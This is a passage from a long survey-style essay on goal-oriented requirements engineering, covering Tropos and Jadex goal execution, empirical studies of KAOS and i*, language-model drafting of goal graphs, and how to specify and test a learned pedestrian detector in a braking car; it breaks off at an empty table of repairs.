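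By this point the citizen's goal of getting cultural information no longer appears in the program and does not affect how it runs. JACK agents can have explicit goals, but the code that Bresciani and colleagues print contains only agents, capabilities, beliefs, events and plans. An engineer can find out why the plan exists by tracing it back through the agent, the actor and the search to the citizen, if somebody has kept the diagrams up to date.

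Bresciani and colleagues don't recommend Tropos for embedded software, because the surroundings of such programs are engineered and have no identifiable stakeholders. This reason doesn't apply to the car's brake controller, which is embedded software but operates around pedestrians who clearly have a stake in it.

### Checking when a goal begins and ends

The i* diagrams also leave out time. A student who has passed an exam no longer needs a mark from her teacher, but the diagram shows the same dependency before and after the exam. *Specifying and Analyzing Early Requirements in Tropos* (Fuxman, Liu and colleagues, 2004) presents Formal Tropos, which adds conditions written in a temporal logic like the one in KAOS. A creation condition must hold when an actor begins to want something, and a fulfilment condition must hold when the actor gets it. For the student's dependency, the creation condition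 is that she doesn't yet have a passing mark, and the fulfilment condition is that the teacher has marked the exam.

Their T-Tool translates these conditions into the input of a model checker, a program that searches the histories a model allows. The engineer can state an assertion, which should be true in every history, or a possibility, which should be true in at least one. If an assertion is false, the checker can produce a history that violates it.

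One draft of the exam model allowed a student to receive a mark without handing anything in. Another problem was that the teacher could wait for an answer from a student who never meant to take the exam. This can happen only in a model with at least two students, because the teacher doesn't hold the exam unless somebody wants to pass it.

The full model had 33 classes, such as student and mark, and 229 constraints. The checker handled 477 yes-or-no variables with one instance of each class and 1,077 with two. Fuxman and colleagues tried four assertions on a version that still contained errors. One assertion, that every mark belongs to an answer, was false, but the checker reported it as valid when they allowed only one student. When they allowed two, it found a three-step counterexample.

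In that larger model, an exhaustive search with all the constraints exceeded the one-hour limit for all four assertions. Searching with a hand-picked subset of the constraints settled two of them. For the other two, the only evidence is that the checker found no counterexample within nine or ten steps.

The T-Tool also checks less than the diagram contains, because it first reduces goals, softgoals, tasks and resources alike to records that are either fulfilled or not. A successful check shows that the engineers' account of exams agrees with their expectations, up to a certain number of students. It doesn't test whether students want to pass, or whether any program behaves as the model describes. Pistore, Roveri and Busetta come closer to testing a program by using model checking to verify whether business processes written for web services satisfy their Tropos requirements.

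### Goals, beliefs and plans as data

A programmer who wants to keep a goal in the program itself needs a language that can store goals. Bresciani and colleagues took their vocabulary for mental states from belief-desire-intention (BDI) architectures, which Rao and Georgeff described in a practical form in 1995. Morandini's *Goal-Oriented Development of Self-Adaptive Systems* (2011) uses Jadex, a BDI platform, for Tropos4AS, his extension of Tropos. Tropos4AS keeps the goal model in the running program, so the program can switch between the alternatives in the model.

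A Jadex program has three stores:

- **Beliefs** are facts about the program and its surroundings, such as the charge of a battery.
- **Goals** are targets, such as an empty dust box, with conditions for when they begin and end.
- **Plans** are pieces of ordinary code, each with a label that names the goal or message that triggers it.

The "desires" are the goals, and an "intention" is a plan that the program has selected and is carrying out. The program repeats the following loop:

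1. A goal becomes active, because a plan activates it or because the beliefs now satisfy its creation condition. Some goals are active from the start.
2. The program collects the plans that this goal triggers and that are applicable in the current situation.
3. If there are several, the program selects one, either in a fixed order or by a rule that the programmer supplies.
4. The program runs the plan. If the plan fails, it tries another, and if no applicable plan succeeds, the goal fails.
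5. The program drops the goal once the beliefs satisfy its target condition. A goal of the "maintain" type stays, and triggers plans again whenever its condition stops being true.

One of Morandini's examples is a simulated cleaning robot with a maintain goal of keeping an area clean. Its two alternative subgoals are to clean fine dust in offices and to clean coarse dirt outside. While the robot is cleaning an office, its sensor detects gravel, so the office goal fails. The program returns to the parent goal, selects the outdoor goal and clears the gravel. In ordinary Tropos, clearing the gravel would satisfy the parent goal, because an OR-refinement needs only one successful branch. In Tropos4AS, the parent goal has its own condition, which is still false because dust remains, so the program returns to the office goal.

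### What survives the translation

Morandini's tool generates Jadex code from a Tropos4AS model. Some of the model's concepts have a direct counterpart in the code, but others lose part of their meaning.

| In the model | In the program | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Actor | An agent definition that lists goals, plans and beliefs | Only parts of the software get one, and the stakeholders stay on paper |
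| Goal | A goal entry | Jadex goals cannot activate subgoals directly |
| Plan | A plan entry and the outline of a Java file | A programmer has to write the steps |
| Resource | A belief entry | Little |
| Softgoal | A belief entry with a number for its importance | Nobody negotiates what is good enough |
| AND-refinement | An extra plan that activates every subgoal | If a subgoal fails, nothing undoes the completed steps |
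| OR-refinement | An extra plan for each branch | The program selects a branch by its score |
| Dependency | A request that the other agent accepts or refuses | Trust and commitment drop out |

Morandini omits trust because of the assumption that the agents belong to one cooperative system. The carmaker's dependency on its data supplier would therefore lose the feature that made it worth drawing.

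To score a branch, the program multiplies the importance of each softgoal by the branch's contribution to it, a number between −1 and 1, and adds up the products. In a travel-agency example, Morandini rates comfort at 1 and reasonable cost at 0.1 for business customers, and the same softgoals at 0.2 and 1 for students. Suppose, with invented contributions, that a hotel has 0.8 for comfort and −0.5 for cost, and that a campsite has the reverse. The scores are:

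- **Business customer:** 0.75 for the hotel and −0.42 for the campsite
- **Student:** −0.34 for the hotel and 0.70 for the campsite

Scoring can settle conflicts that the label rules of Giorgini and colleagues leave open, but it is the kind of weighted sum that Letier and van Lamsweerde criticised. It also takes the final judgement on a softgoal away from the customer, because the travel program applies numbers that somebody set beforehand.

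### Five versions of a cleaning robot

Morandini tested Tropos4AS on a second simulated robot, which collects waste, avoids obstacles and recharges its battery. His team revised the model and the code over five versions. They changed the first version before programming it, and ran each of the others 1,000 times in randomly varied rooms, with each run lasting 30 seconds.

| Version | Main change | Waste collected per run | Crashes per run | Flat batteries in 1,000 runs |
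|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | First version tested | 11.7 | 19.9 | 14 |
| 3 | Avoids obstacles | 8.1 | 0.17 | 13 |
| 4 | Cleans up wet waste | 13.6 | 0.13 | 33 |
| 5 | Heads for the nearest known waste | 14.2 | 0.10 | 16 |

The robot collected less waste in version 3 because it kept its distance from obstacles and took longer routes. In version 4 its battery ran flat much more often, although nobody had changed how it recharges. Morandini's explanation is that a robot that cleans more also has to look for a waste bin more often, and could end up too far from a charging station. The goals of cleaning and keeping the battery charged were both written in the program, but neither entry showed that pursuing one would hurt the other. Morandini also reports that goals active at the same time produced behaviour that was hard to understand and debug, and that some conditions misfired because the program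 had not updated its beliefs in time.

The table shows people improving a robot with the help of tests. It doesn't show whether they would have done worse without Tropos4AS, because nobody built a robot by another method for comparison. While running, the robot adapts only by switching between goals and plans it already has.

Morandini also compared the modelling languages themselves. Twelve people from one research group each modelled one system in Tropos and another in Tropos4AS, and an expert checked the models against four scenarios. The median model handled all four in Tropos4AS and three in Tropos. Tropos4AS was likely to have some advantage because it has notation for conditions and failures that Tropos lacks. *Engineering requirements for adaptive systems* (Morandini, Penserini and colleagues, 2017) also cites two controlled experiments in support of Tropos4AS. Neither the comparison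 nor the experiments show that the finished programs adapt better.

Souza, Lapouchnian and colleagues take another approach in *Awareness Requirements for Adaptive Systems*. Their awareness requirements are about whether other requirements succeed or fail while the program runs. For the braking car, one might be that the detector's accuracy goal fails at no more than one crossing in a thousand. The software would then need a feedback loop to count failures and respond to them.

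### A goal that somebody can delete

If a modeller deletes the detector's goal from an i* diagram, the car drives exactly as before. If a programmer deletes the goal of emptying the dust box from the cleaning robot, nothing triggers the plans that empty it. The word "goal" therefore needs a qualifier:

- An **assigned goal** is one that designers give a component on paper, such as the detector's.
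- An **encoded goal** is one that a program stores as data and acts on, such as the robot's.
- An **inferred goal** is one that an observer reads off from behaviour, as people do when they take Dennett's intentional stance.

Suppose a programmer rewrote the brake controller as a BDI program. A report from the detector adds the belief "pedestrian in path", which creates the goal "car stopped". The program has two plans for this goal, one that only brakes and one that also sounds the horn.

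After a needless stop, an engineer could use the program's log to see which plan ran, which goal triggered it and which belief created the goal. If the belief came from a false report, the fault was in the detector and the controller worked correctly. Because the program recorded the belief before it braked, the engineer can use the log to refute anyone who later attributes a different belief to it.

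The engineer can also change the goal and repeat the same tests. For example, she could require three reports in a row before the goal becomes active, run both versions on the same recorded drives, and count the late stops and the needless ones.

A program can still count an encoded goal as achieved when it isn't. The program checks the goal against its beliefs, so the robot's goal of emptying the dust box ends when the sensor reads "empty", even if the sensor is broken. Jadex also assumes that any applicable plan can achieve its goal completely. If a programmer gave the goal "car stopped" no target condition and attached a plan that only sounds the horn, the program would count the goal as achieved once the horn had sounded.

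These methods also depend on people to write the plans. Morandini's tool generates only the outline of each plan, and a programmer has to fill it in. In Bresciani and colleagues' procedure, an actor that takes on a goal gets a plan from its existing list of capabilities, and no step extends the list. A robot with no plan for mud will therefore fail in mud, however precise its goal is. But a fixed list lets an engineer read every plan for "car stopped" before anybody drives the car. She can't do this for the detector, because nobody wrote plans for it.

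### Stored intentions next to a language model

A 2025 survey by Agiollo and Omicini covers work that builds machine learning into BDI agents, which use goal structures of this kind. *Towards an Intention Abstraction Layer for Autonomous Industrial Systems* (Markaj, Höfer and Gehlhoff, 2026) instead puts a store of intentions between the people or programs that set goals in a factory and the machines that carry them out. The store is meant to keep the reasons that normally get lost when engineers turn goals into machine settings. Without those reasons, a machine may keep working on an order that the customer has cancelled.

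In the one reported test, a production scheduler registers a plan to run a batch from 14:00 to 16:00 at about 92% of peak load. An energy manager registers a limit of 80% from 13:00 to 17:00. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, turns each sentence into a stored intention, using terms from a fixed vocabulary. Ordinary code then compares the two, finds that the batch exceeds the limit by 12 percentage points, and suggests delaying it until 17:00 or reducing its load.

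Whether a stored goal governs behaviour depends on which part of the system uses it. In Jadex, the loop that starts plans uses the goals, so a plan that only a goal can trigger will not run without that goal. If a programmer copies a stored goal into a language model's prompt, the goal may influence the output, but no code ensures that the output serves it. In Markaj and colleagues' system, the language model's work ends once it has translated the sentence, and the stored intentions determine only which warnings and suggestions appear. The layer "advises but does not enforce", and a person or the program that owns the intention decides whether to accept a suggestion.

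The test is weak evidence even for the warnings. The factory was a simple simulation, and Markaj and colleagues recorded the language model's output so that others could reproduce the result. The model translated two clear sentences correctly, but that is a poor basis for estimating how often it would misread an operator. A scheduler could also register one intention and carry out another. Markaj and colleagues plan to infer intentions from what the programs do and compare them with the registered ones, but haven't yet built that part.

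## What practice and experiments have shown

A direct test of KAOS, i* or Tropos would compare similar projects with and without goal models, but few companies will pay to build the same system twice. Most of the evidence instead comes from single projects, small experiments and questionnaires, and the people who designed the methods produced much of it.

### Twenty KAOS projects

In 2004 van Lamsweerde described about 20 industrial projects at CEDITI, a spin-off from his university. The systems included a phone service over television cable, drug dispatching and support for hospital emergencies, and two preliminary studies dealt with air traffic control. Of the seven models whose sizes he gives, the largest had 640 goals, 440 requirements and 315 agents, and the smallest had 56 goals, 50 requirements and 24 agents.

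A medium-sized project kept one or two consultants busy for two to five months. They delivered the model and a requirements document of 100 to 300 pages, and typically divided their time as follows:

| Activity | Share of the work |
|---|---|
| Interviews | 16% |
| Transcripts, summaries and other sources | 27% |
| Modelling goals, objects, agents and operations | 33% |
| Checking with stakeholders, negotiating, revising | 9% |
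| Other | 15% |

In most projects, the customers agreed that the document was "incomparably better" than those they had seen before. Managers studied the goal diagrams closely, especially the alternatives and the assignments of responsibility, but took little interest in UML object models. Most projects did not use formal analysis, but the consultants used the refinement patterns informally, and van Lamsweerde found them very helpful for noticing missing goals.

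It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from KAOS. The customers had also paid consultants to spend months analysing their goals, and consultants using a different method might have pleased them too. Van Lamsweerde reports what customers thought of the documents, but not how the finished systems performed. He also warns that building good goal models is difficult and that unskilled analysts need more support than KAOS gave them.

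### i* in the hands of other analysts

Estrada, Martínez Rebollar and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the i\* Framework*, gave i* to analysts who mostly had not used it before. The study involved Care Technologies, whose tool generates complete information systems from object-oriented models. The company had no method for identifying requirements, and Estrada and colleagues wanted to know what i* would need before it could serve as one.

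The eight analysts formed three teams. One team knew i* well, one knew a little, and one knew nothing about it, so all of them received training first. Over nine months they modelled three real projects, and the teams did not exchange information. The models had these average sizes:

| Project | Actors | Dependencies | Elements inside the actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical meetings | 12 | 55 | 70 |
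| Golf tournaments | 8 | 42 | 103 |
| Car rental | 13 | 143 | 219 |

The analysts then marked nine features of i*, agreeing on each mark in a meeting.

| Mark | Features |
|---|---|
| Well supported | Expressiveness, suitability for the domain |
| Not well supported | Refinement, repeatability, managing complexity, traceability |
| Not supported | Modularity, reuse, scalability |

Most of the low marks arise because i* offers no way to build a large model out of smaller ones. The car-rental analysts had to model every business process at the same level of detail, with nothing to show which activity belonged to which process. Adding one new process could affect every model they had already drawn. They also had no overview to start from, because the dependency diagram is already detailed.

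The analysts all agreed that i* expresses things their usual notations leave out. They could find a bottleneck by looking for an actor that many others depend on, and a vulnerable party by looking for an actor that depends on many others. Yu designed i* for this kind of analysis.

Estrada and colleagues chose the nine features to suit a company that generates code, where every element of one model needs a counterpart in the next. A team using i* only to discuss a reorganisation would care less about some of the low marks. John Mylopoulos, one of Tropos's designers, took part in the study, so hostility to the method doesn't explain the result. However, the group later proposed its own extension of i*, so it had a reason to emphasise the faults the extension would fix.

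Estrada and colleagues knew of only one earlier study, by Alistair Mavin and Neil Maiden in 2003, in which people other than i* researchers had tried i* in practice. Maiden's group used i* in requirements work for air traffic control. The 2003 study evaluated i* together with other techniques, including walking through scenarios with the people involved, so any benefit it found is hard to credit to i* alone.

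### Whether two analysts draw the same model

Estrada and colleagues defined repeatability as getting the same i* model when different people model the same domain. The low mark for repeatability bears on whether the goals and dependencies in a diagram are more than one modeller's opinion, a question that remained open in i* itself.

In their example from the golf tournaments, a golfer has to pay the organiser to register. Analysts who focused on the act of paying drew this as a task dependency, while those who focused on the money drew it as a resource dependency. Estrada and colleagues found similar inconsistencies in published i* models. Some of these models even showed the relation backwards, with the party that delivers as the vulnerable one.

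By Yu's definitions, the golf analysts disagreed about whether the organiser prescribes how golfers must pay, a fact that the organiser could have confirmed. The analysts seem instead to have chosen according to what they wanted to emphasise, and Estrada and colleagues blame this on definitions that only experts can apply with confidence.

The analysts' training also affected the models. The team that normally drew class diagrams used the i* concepts as if they were the ones it already knew. The experienced i* team followed the method faithfully, but its models were often too abstract to yield software requirements.

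Two analysts could both apply the definitions correctly and still disagree about what someone wants. One might decide that an insurer's claims manager wants to save money, and the other that she wants to protect patients from needless treatment. Estrada and colleagues report no disagreement of this kind, and they give no figure for how often the analysts' models matched. To measure agreement, researchers could have several analysts work separately from the same interviews and count the goals and links that appear in more than one model. They could then ask the people interviewed about those that appear in only one.

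High agreement between analysts would not prove that the goals are real, because analysts who learned from the same textbook may make the same mistake. Low agreement would be more informative, because it would show that a single analyst's diagram is a proposal that the people it depicts still have to confirm.

### What readers make of the diagrams

Goal models are also meant to help people who didn't draw them. In a family of controlled experiments, Hadar and colleagues (2013) compared Tropos models with use cases, which describe requirements as interactions between a user and a system. Participants understood the Tropos models better but spent more time on them.

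Engelsman and Wieringa (2014), in *Understandability of Goal Concepts by Requirements Engineering Experts*, studied a different goal language, ARMOR, which is used to model business goals and the structure of companies. In an earlier experiment, practising enterprise architects had misunderstood several of its concepts. When Engelsman and Wieringa repeated the experiment with experts in requirements engineering, the experts made fewer mistakes, but of similar types. Inexperience is therefore unlikely to be the only cause, and the concepts themselves are probably hard to tell apart.

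Some of the difficulty may lie in the symbols. Moody and colleagues (2010) checked the i* notation against principles for designing readable diagrams and found serious flaws. In i*, a goal is an oval, a task is a hexagon and a resource is a rectangle. Nothing about a hexagon suggests a task, so a newcomer has to memorise what each shape means. Moody and colleagues didn't test the notation with readers, so their critique doesn't show how many mistakes better symbols would prevent.

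### Many papers and few users

Horkoff and colleagues (2019), in *Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering: An Extended Systematic Mapping Study*, classified the 246 most-cited publications in the field. They found many new ideas that few people cited, while a few authors and papers received most of the citations. Case studies and papers that build on earlier work had become slightly more common. Interest in the field had grown overall, but these figures measure only researchers' interest.

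*Does Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering Achieve Its Goal?* (Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2017) examined 246 highly cited papers, taken from an earlier collection by Horkoff and others, for signs that the research had reached industry. According to a summary on the blog Chuniversiteit, 86% of the papers had no co-author from industry or an applied research institute. Of the 120 papers with case studies, 76.7% tested whether a new approach was feasible, and the other 23.3% tested whether an existing one was useful. Five in six case studies took place under artificial conditions.

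They also sent a questionnaire to 46 practitioners. About two-thirds of the respondents knew of goal-oriented methods, but few used them. Those with experience of the methods saw benefits but worried about the extra work and about large projects, and Estrada's analysts had the same complaint. Others saw no need for the methods or found them too hard to adopt. The 46 came from the researchers' own contacts, who probably know more about goal models than most engineers, so awareness across industry may be lower.

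The surveys reported in *Status Quo in Requirements Engineering* (2018) found that practitioners often document requirements as text and rarely change the specifications afterwards. Leaving specifications unchanged is a problem for goal models, which are little help in tracing code once they are out of date.

The evidence that goals help is stronger than the evidence that people use KAOS or i*. Many of the practitioners in the 2017 study already thought in terms of goals and agreed that doing so has value, but they had little consensus on what a goal is, so their agreement doesn't support any particular method. Van Lamsweerde's consultants got much of their benefit from asking "why?" and "how?" and from checking for missing subgoals, which an analyst could also do with a numbered list. A sceptical manager would want a comparison between a goal diagram and a plain list of the same goals, which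 none of these studies made.

### Drafting goals from interviews

If effort is the main obstacle, making the models easier to build could lead more people to use them. In van Lamsweerde's projects, reading transcripts and other sources and building the model took 60% of the effort. A language model can attempt both tasks.

In *Generative Goal Modeling*, Sharfuddin and Breaux (2025) used interviews in which students asked other students about web applications such as email or online shopping. They gave GPT-4o the interviews a few turns at a time, along with van Lamsweerde's definition of a goal, and asked it to list the goals and the phrases that supported them. A goal missing from one run would appear in another, so they ran the extraction ten times. A program then grouped similar goals and picked one at random from each group.

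The grouping sometimes loses goals. One group from an email interview contained "Search emails effectively", "Tag emails for later action" and "Ensure important emails are not missed by checking the spam folder". These are different needs, but only one goal from the group goes forward. Sharfuddin and Breaux estimate that about 80% of the groups contain a single goal.

They evaluated the method on 15 transcripts and report three figures:

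- The phrases that GPT-4o cited did support the goal in 98.7% of cases.
- GPT-4o found 62.0% of the goals that people had drawn from the same interviews.
- Human annotators judged 72.2% of its refinement links to be accurate.

The 62.0% is hard to interpret without knowing how many of one student's goals a second student would have found. If the second student would have found 65%, GPT-4o is about as good as a person, but if the second student would have found 95%, GPT-4o misses many goals that a person would find. The figure for refinement links is worrying for KAOS because its argument for a top-level goal depends on every link below it. If errors fell on links at random, a graph with ten links would have no errors about 4% of the time (0.722 to the tenth power).

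### Drafting KAOS graphs by staged argument

Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *QUARE*, start from a project description of between 58 and 323 words, with no interviews. Their system works in stages:

1. GPT-4o-mini drafts requirements five times, each time with a prompt for a different concern: safety, efficiency, sustainability, security and privacy, or responsibility to society and regulators.
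2. A program picks out pairs of requirements with similar wording, and the language model labels each pair as a duplicate or a conflict.
3. For each conflict, the differently prompted copies of the model produce proposals and objections in turn, for up to three rounds.
4. The system merges duplicates and arranges the rest as strategic, tactical and operational goals.
5. The language model compares the result with clauses from safety or security standards.

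Cheng and colleagues tested QUARE on five projects, including an autonomous car, a cash machine and a library. They compared it with two rival systems, MARE and iReDev, which they rebuilt from published descriptions because neither had public code. A language model scored the results on a scale from 1 to 5. Two people also scored a sample of 74 requirements without knowing which system had produced each one.

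| Measure | MARE | iReDev | QUARE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements per project | 24.4 | 28.1 | 35.0 |
| Clauses of the standards covered | 47.6% | 47.8% | 98.2% |
| Verifiability, scored by the language model | 3.95 | 3.95 | 4.97 |
| Verifiability, scored by people | 4.00 | 4.05 | 4.27 |
| Feasibility, scored by the language model | 3.73 | 3.73 | 4.97 |
| Feasibility, scored by people | 4.27 | 4.27 | 4.30 |

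QUARE leads in feasibility by more than one point when the language model does the scoring and by 0.03 when people do. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the language model responds to surface signs of measurability, such as numbers and references to standards. They also write that the language model and the people both rank QUARE first on all five criteria, but in their table the language model scores MARE higher for unambiguous wording.

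The coverage figure also comes from a language model, and it includes clauses that the requirements only partially satisfy. Cheng and colleagues credit QUARE's advantage to its last stage, which matches requirements to clauses but, they say, leaves the requirements unchanged. This stage can therefore find more matches, but it can't improve the requirements.

All three systems passed the structural test, which requires that the graph has no loops and that every lower goal connects to a higher one. This test is far weaker than the KAOS conditions for a correct refinement, because it doesn't require the subgoals to guarantee the parent goal. The output format has fields for a goal's description, quality, level and rationale, but no field for the agent responsible for it, even though a KAOS refinement is meant to end with that agent.

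In one conflict over the autonomous car, the safety prompt led to a requirement that the car combine and check its sensor data within 500 milliseconds, while the efficiency prompt led to a limit of 30 milliseconds. After three rounds of staged argument, the requirements included a fast path of 30 milliseconds for at least 99% of cases, a thorough check of up to 500 milliseconds that runs separately when something looks abnormal, and a rule that the car plans with the fast result in the meantime.

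Cheng and colleagues say that this rule sacrifices neither safety nor efficiency. But a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres in half a second, and under this rule it does so on unchecked data in the cases that looked abnormal. That may be a reasonable compromise, but in KAOS terms it weakens a safety goal, and a carmaker would want a person to make that decision.

The 99% has no clear origin either. *Trust at Your Own Peril* (2025) compared systems engineering documents written by language models with documents written by experts, and found that the models define requirements too early, give estimates without support, and specify too much. The comparison did not include goal models, but the 99%, which appears halfway through a negotiation between prompts, looks like an unsupported estimate too.

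### A record of why each requirement won

A largely overlapping team, Cheng, Kim and colleagues (2026), tried to make such decisions easier to inspect with *ArgRE*, which keeps most of QUARE but replaces its method of settling conflicts. *ArgRE* treats each proposal, objection and revision as an argument that may attack others. Following a rule from Phan Minh Dung's 1995 theory of argumentation, it accepts an argument if every argument that attacks it is itself attacked by an accepted one. An argument that nothing attacks is therefore accepted at once.

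In the sensor example, the rule has the odd effect of bringing back the 500-millisecond limit. The final design replaces an intermediate design, which had replaced that limit. Once the final design defeats the intermediate one, and an endorsement of the final design defeats the original objection, no undefeated argument against the limit remains. The system therefore accepts both the limit and the design that was meant to supersede it. Cheng and colleagues merge the two in a later stage and keep the old limit as a traceable ancestor.

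ArgRE covered 84.7% of the clauses in the standards, compared with 98.2% for the same system without the argumentation rule. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the drop in coverage to requirements that the stricter rule excludes. In return, an engineer can trace a requirement back through the objections it survived, but a complete trace existed for only 40.9% of accepted requirements on average, and for 19.0% in the car project.

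Three outside raters scored how well ArgRE and the version without argumentation justified 21 requirements that both had accepted. ArgRE averaged 4.32 out of 5 and the other version 3.07. The lower score was to be expected, because the raters saw ArgRE's argument graph and traces but only the final list of requirements from the other version. The raters also agreed only weakly with one another, with an agreement coefficient of 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

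GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini both date from 2024, and newer models may well draft better graphs, but that would not fix the way these studies judge them. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare ArgRE's goal graphs with any outside reference, and that only people who know the domain can say whether a graph captures what a system needs. They suggest that reviewers save time by starting with the goals that drew objections. This would not lead reviewers to a subgoal that no prompt produced, such as the easily missed one in van Lamsweerde's railway example, because nobody can object to a goal that hasn't been written down.

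## Learned components: assigning a goal to a model trained from data

A reviewer can check a goal graph for what is missing, but can't check the rule inside the braking car's detector that way because nobody wrote it. The detector's developers chose a neural network and a set of labelled pictures, and training adjusted the network's parameters until its outputs mostly matched the labels. An engineer using KAOS can still assign the detector a goal, image ⇒ ◊≤d2 report, but can do less with it than with the brake controller's goal.

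### What training changes in D, S ⊨ R

R still follows from D and S when the detector is trained from data. If the detector reports exactly the pedestrians in its frames and the rest of the chain holds, the car brakes exactly when it should. Programmers can show that ordinary code meets S, but it is difficult to show the same for a trained detector.

The literature uses the letter S for two things. Bennaceur and colleagues include the training data, the trained model and its thresholds in S. Similarly, *Applying a Requirements-Focused Agile Management Approach for Machine Learning-Enabled Systems* (Romao, Araújo and colleagues, 2026) describes a trained model as "a learned specification derived from data". In this usage, S is whatever the detector does. For Zave and Jackson, S is what the detector must do, so a detector that ignores wheelchair users violates S. In the first usage, S itself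 would be wrong. S has Zave and Jackson's meaning below, because only that meaning lets an engineer call the detector faulty.

Berry, in *Requirements Engineering for Artificial Intelligence*, asks how to specify a learned component so that someone can decide whether it is correct. His example is a program that finds stop signs in pictures. "Return only images that contain stop signs" is easy to write, but nobody can turn it into a procedure that identifies all and only those images. He proposes specifying measures, acceptable values for them, and the context that explains why those values are acceptable.

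Suppose 200 of 1,000 pictures contain a stop sign, and the program returns 400 pictures, 190 of which contain one. Its recall, the share of stop-sign pictures it found, is 190/200 = 95%. Its precision, the share of returned pictures that contain a stop sign, is 190/400 = 47.5%. These figures are acceptable if a company uses the program to collect training pictures, because its staff can throw out the 210 wrong ones and have to check only 400 pictures instead of 1,000. They would be dangerous in a self-driving car, where nobody has time to check and the false reports would cause needless stops and rear-end collisions.

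Berry suggests setting the thresholds at the recall and precision that people achieve on the same task. He argues that a car matching them will have no more accidents than a human driver. This doesn't follow, because these averages don't show who is missed. If one pedestrian in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a detector can reach 99% recall and still miss every wheelchair user.

Berry also adds a statement to D: the data from which the program learned are true and representative of the world. The engineer of the braking car takes her figures from test pictures, so her argument now has this form:

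- **Measurement:** the detector reports the pedestrian in time in 99.9% of the test cases.
- **Domain assumption:** the crossings that the car will meet resemble the test cases.
- **Conclusion:** the detector will report the pedestrian in time at about 99.9% of crossings.

Representative training pictures make a good detector more likely, but the conclusion depends on the test pictures being representative. That assumption is an unusual member of D. Domain properties are supposed to hold whatever the machine does, and a company's decisions can't change the laws of physics. This assumption can become false when a carmaker starts selling in a country with months of snow, even if the software stays the same. It is closer to a demand on the people who choose the test pictures.

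### Requirement or expectation

Under the KAOS rule, the detector's goal is a requirement rather than an expectation, because the detector is part of the software that the carmaker installs.

The best reason to keep calling the detector's goal a requirement is that the carmaker can change the detector. It can choose different training images, retrain the network, adjust the threshold for reporting a detection or refuse to sell the car. It has far less control over drivers and none over fog. The label also affects who is responsible for a failure. If the goal counted as an expectation, a carmaker could disclaim responsibility when the detector misses a child, as it might when a driver ignores the manual.

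Calling the goal an expectation makes sense because the engineer can learn about the detector only as she learns about drivers, by observing a sample of its behaviour and counting errors. She can't correct it by rewriting an instruction, and her company may not even have trained it. Bennaceur and colleagues, for example, started with YOLOv5, an existing detector trained on COCO, a public collection of labelled photographs. An engineer who writes "expectation" beside a goal is also more likely to ask what the car should do when the goal fails.

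Whether the goal is labelled a requirement or an expectation therefore affects the team's work. For a requirement on written code, the team uses a proof or a test, and fixes the code if it fails. For a requirement on a trained detector, the team runs an acceptance test, and trains the detector further if it fails. For an expectation, the car needs a way to detect failures while driving and respond to them safely.

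*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes such a monitor. The method runs a perception component on labelled data and records where it performs reliably. A program then learns rules from these records that predict from the current conditions whether the component will be reliable. These are fuzzy rules, which are if-then rules with gradual terms such as "fairly dark". Before release, engineers can use the rules to decide where the component is suitable and to provide evidence for a safety case. On the road, the monitor applies them to detect unreliable conditions that the engineers failed to rule out.

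With a monitor, the engineer can weaken the detector's goal and assign the remainder elsewhere:

- image ⇒ ◊≤d2 (report ∨ warning)
- After a warning, the controller slows the car enough that a late report still leaves time to stop.

A monitor that always warned would satisfy both goals and make the car useless, so she also needs an Avoid goal against needless warnings. The monitor's rules also come from training, so she has to test them too. That is less of a problem than it seems, because people can read the rules, and it is easier to judge whether it is too dark for the detector than whether something is a pedestrian. However, a monitor that checks conditions such as light won't warn about a wheelchair user whom the detector misses in bright sunshine.

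The detector's goal should be a requirement for the team that trains and releases the detector, with a test that can block the release. For the engineer who designs the controller around the detector, the same goal should be an expectation that will sometimes not be met. If it is labelled only a requirement, she may stop planning for failures once the detector passes the test, and if it is labelled only an expectation, nobody is obliged to improve the detector.

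The detector's measured miss rate is not negotiable, like the domain properties that van Lamsweerde describes in *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*. But it describes only one version of the detector, so the next round of training will change it.

### Finding obstacles by searching for failures

Working backwards from a negated goal, as KAOS engineers do to find obstacles, stops at the detector, because nobody can state the domain properties that link its numbers to its misses. Bennaceur and colleagues reverse the direction in a method called REAL, short for "Requirements Engineering for mAchines that Learn - and Fail". They look for failures in a simulator and infer the obstacles from them:

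1. **Describe the range of scenarios.** Engineers write a grammar that combines a person crossing, the surroundings and a behaviour. Each scenario is D(θ), where θ stands for settings such as the pedestrian's size and the weather.
2. **Search it.** A program generates scenarios, runs them in the driving simulator CARLA, and breeds new ones from those in which the car collides, brakes late or brakes needlessly.
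3. **Filter the failures.** A failure counts only if the scenario is physically plausible and within the conditions for which the engineers intend the car.
4. **Name the obstacles.** Engineers group failures that share a condition and add that condition to a KAOS goal graph.
5. **Repair and repeat.** They change the data, the model, the surrounding system or the requirement, and search again.

A failure passes the filter if D(θ), S ⊭ R and Φ(D(θ)) is true, where Φ is the test for an admissible scenario. Bennaceur and colleagues treat extreme fog as a sign that engineers have not set the limits of use clearly enough, but they count failures in 50% fog as valid because a car could plausibly meet it. They chose this cutoff themselves, without outside stakeholders. A stricter definition of "plausible" removes failures from the list without making the car safer, so whoever writes Φ has considerable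 power. A regulator might insist that the cutoff be fixed before the search starts.

For the braking experiments, they began with the small version of YOLOv5 and varied the conditions:

| Experiment | Runs | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed scenarios, fixed weather | 25 | Unreliable detection of adults and children |
| Adult or child | not stated | Children consistently missed |
| Distance and direction of crossing | 15 per combination and pedestrian type | Failures at short distance |
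| Brightness and contrast of clothing | 15 for adults, 15 for children | Late braking for at least one brightly dressed adult; children still unreliable |
| 50% fog | 5 per pedestrian type | Children consistently missed, adults sometimes detected late |

They sorted the failures by hand into three obstacles: small apparent size, poor contrast or a cluttered background, and reduced visibility.

These obstacles are weaker than those of van Lamsweerde and Letier, which guarantee that the goal fails. A child's height does not guarantee that the detector will miss the child, and after retraining, the detector found children it had previously missed. "Small pedestrian" is therefore an obstacle for one version of the detector, and the evidence for it comes from simulated runs.

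### Five repairs and what each achieved

Bennaceur and colleagues then tried repairs at each level:

| Repair | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
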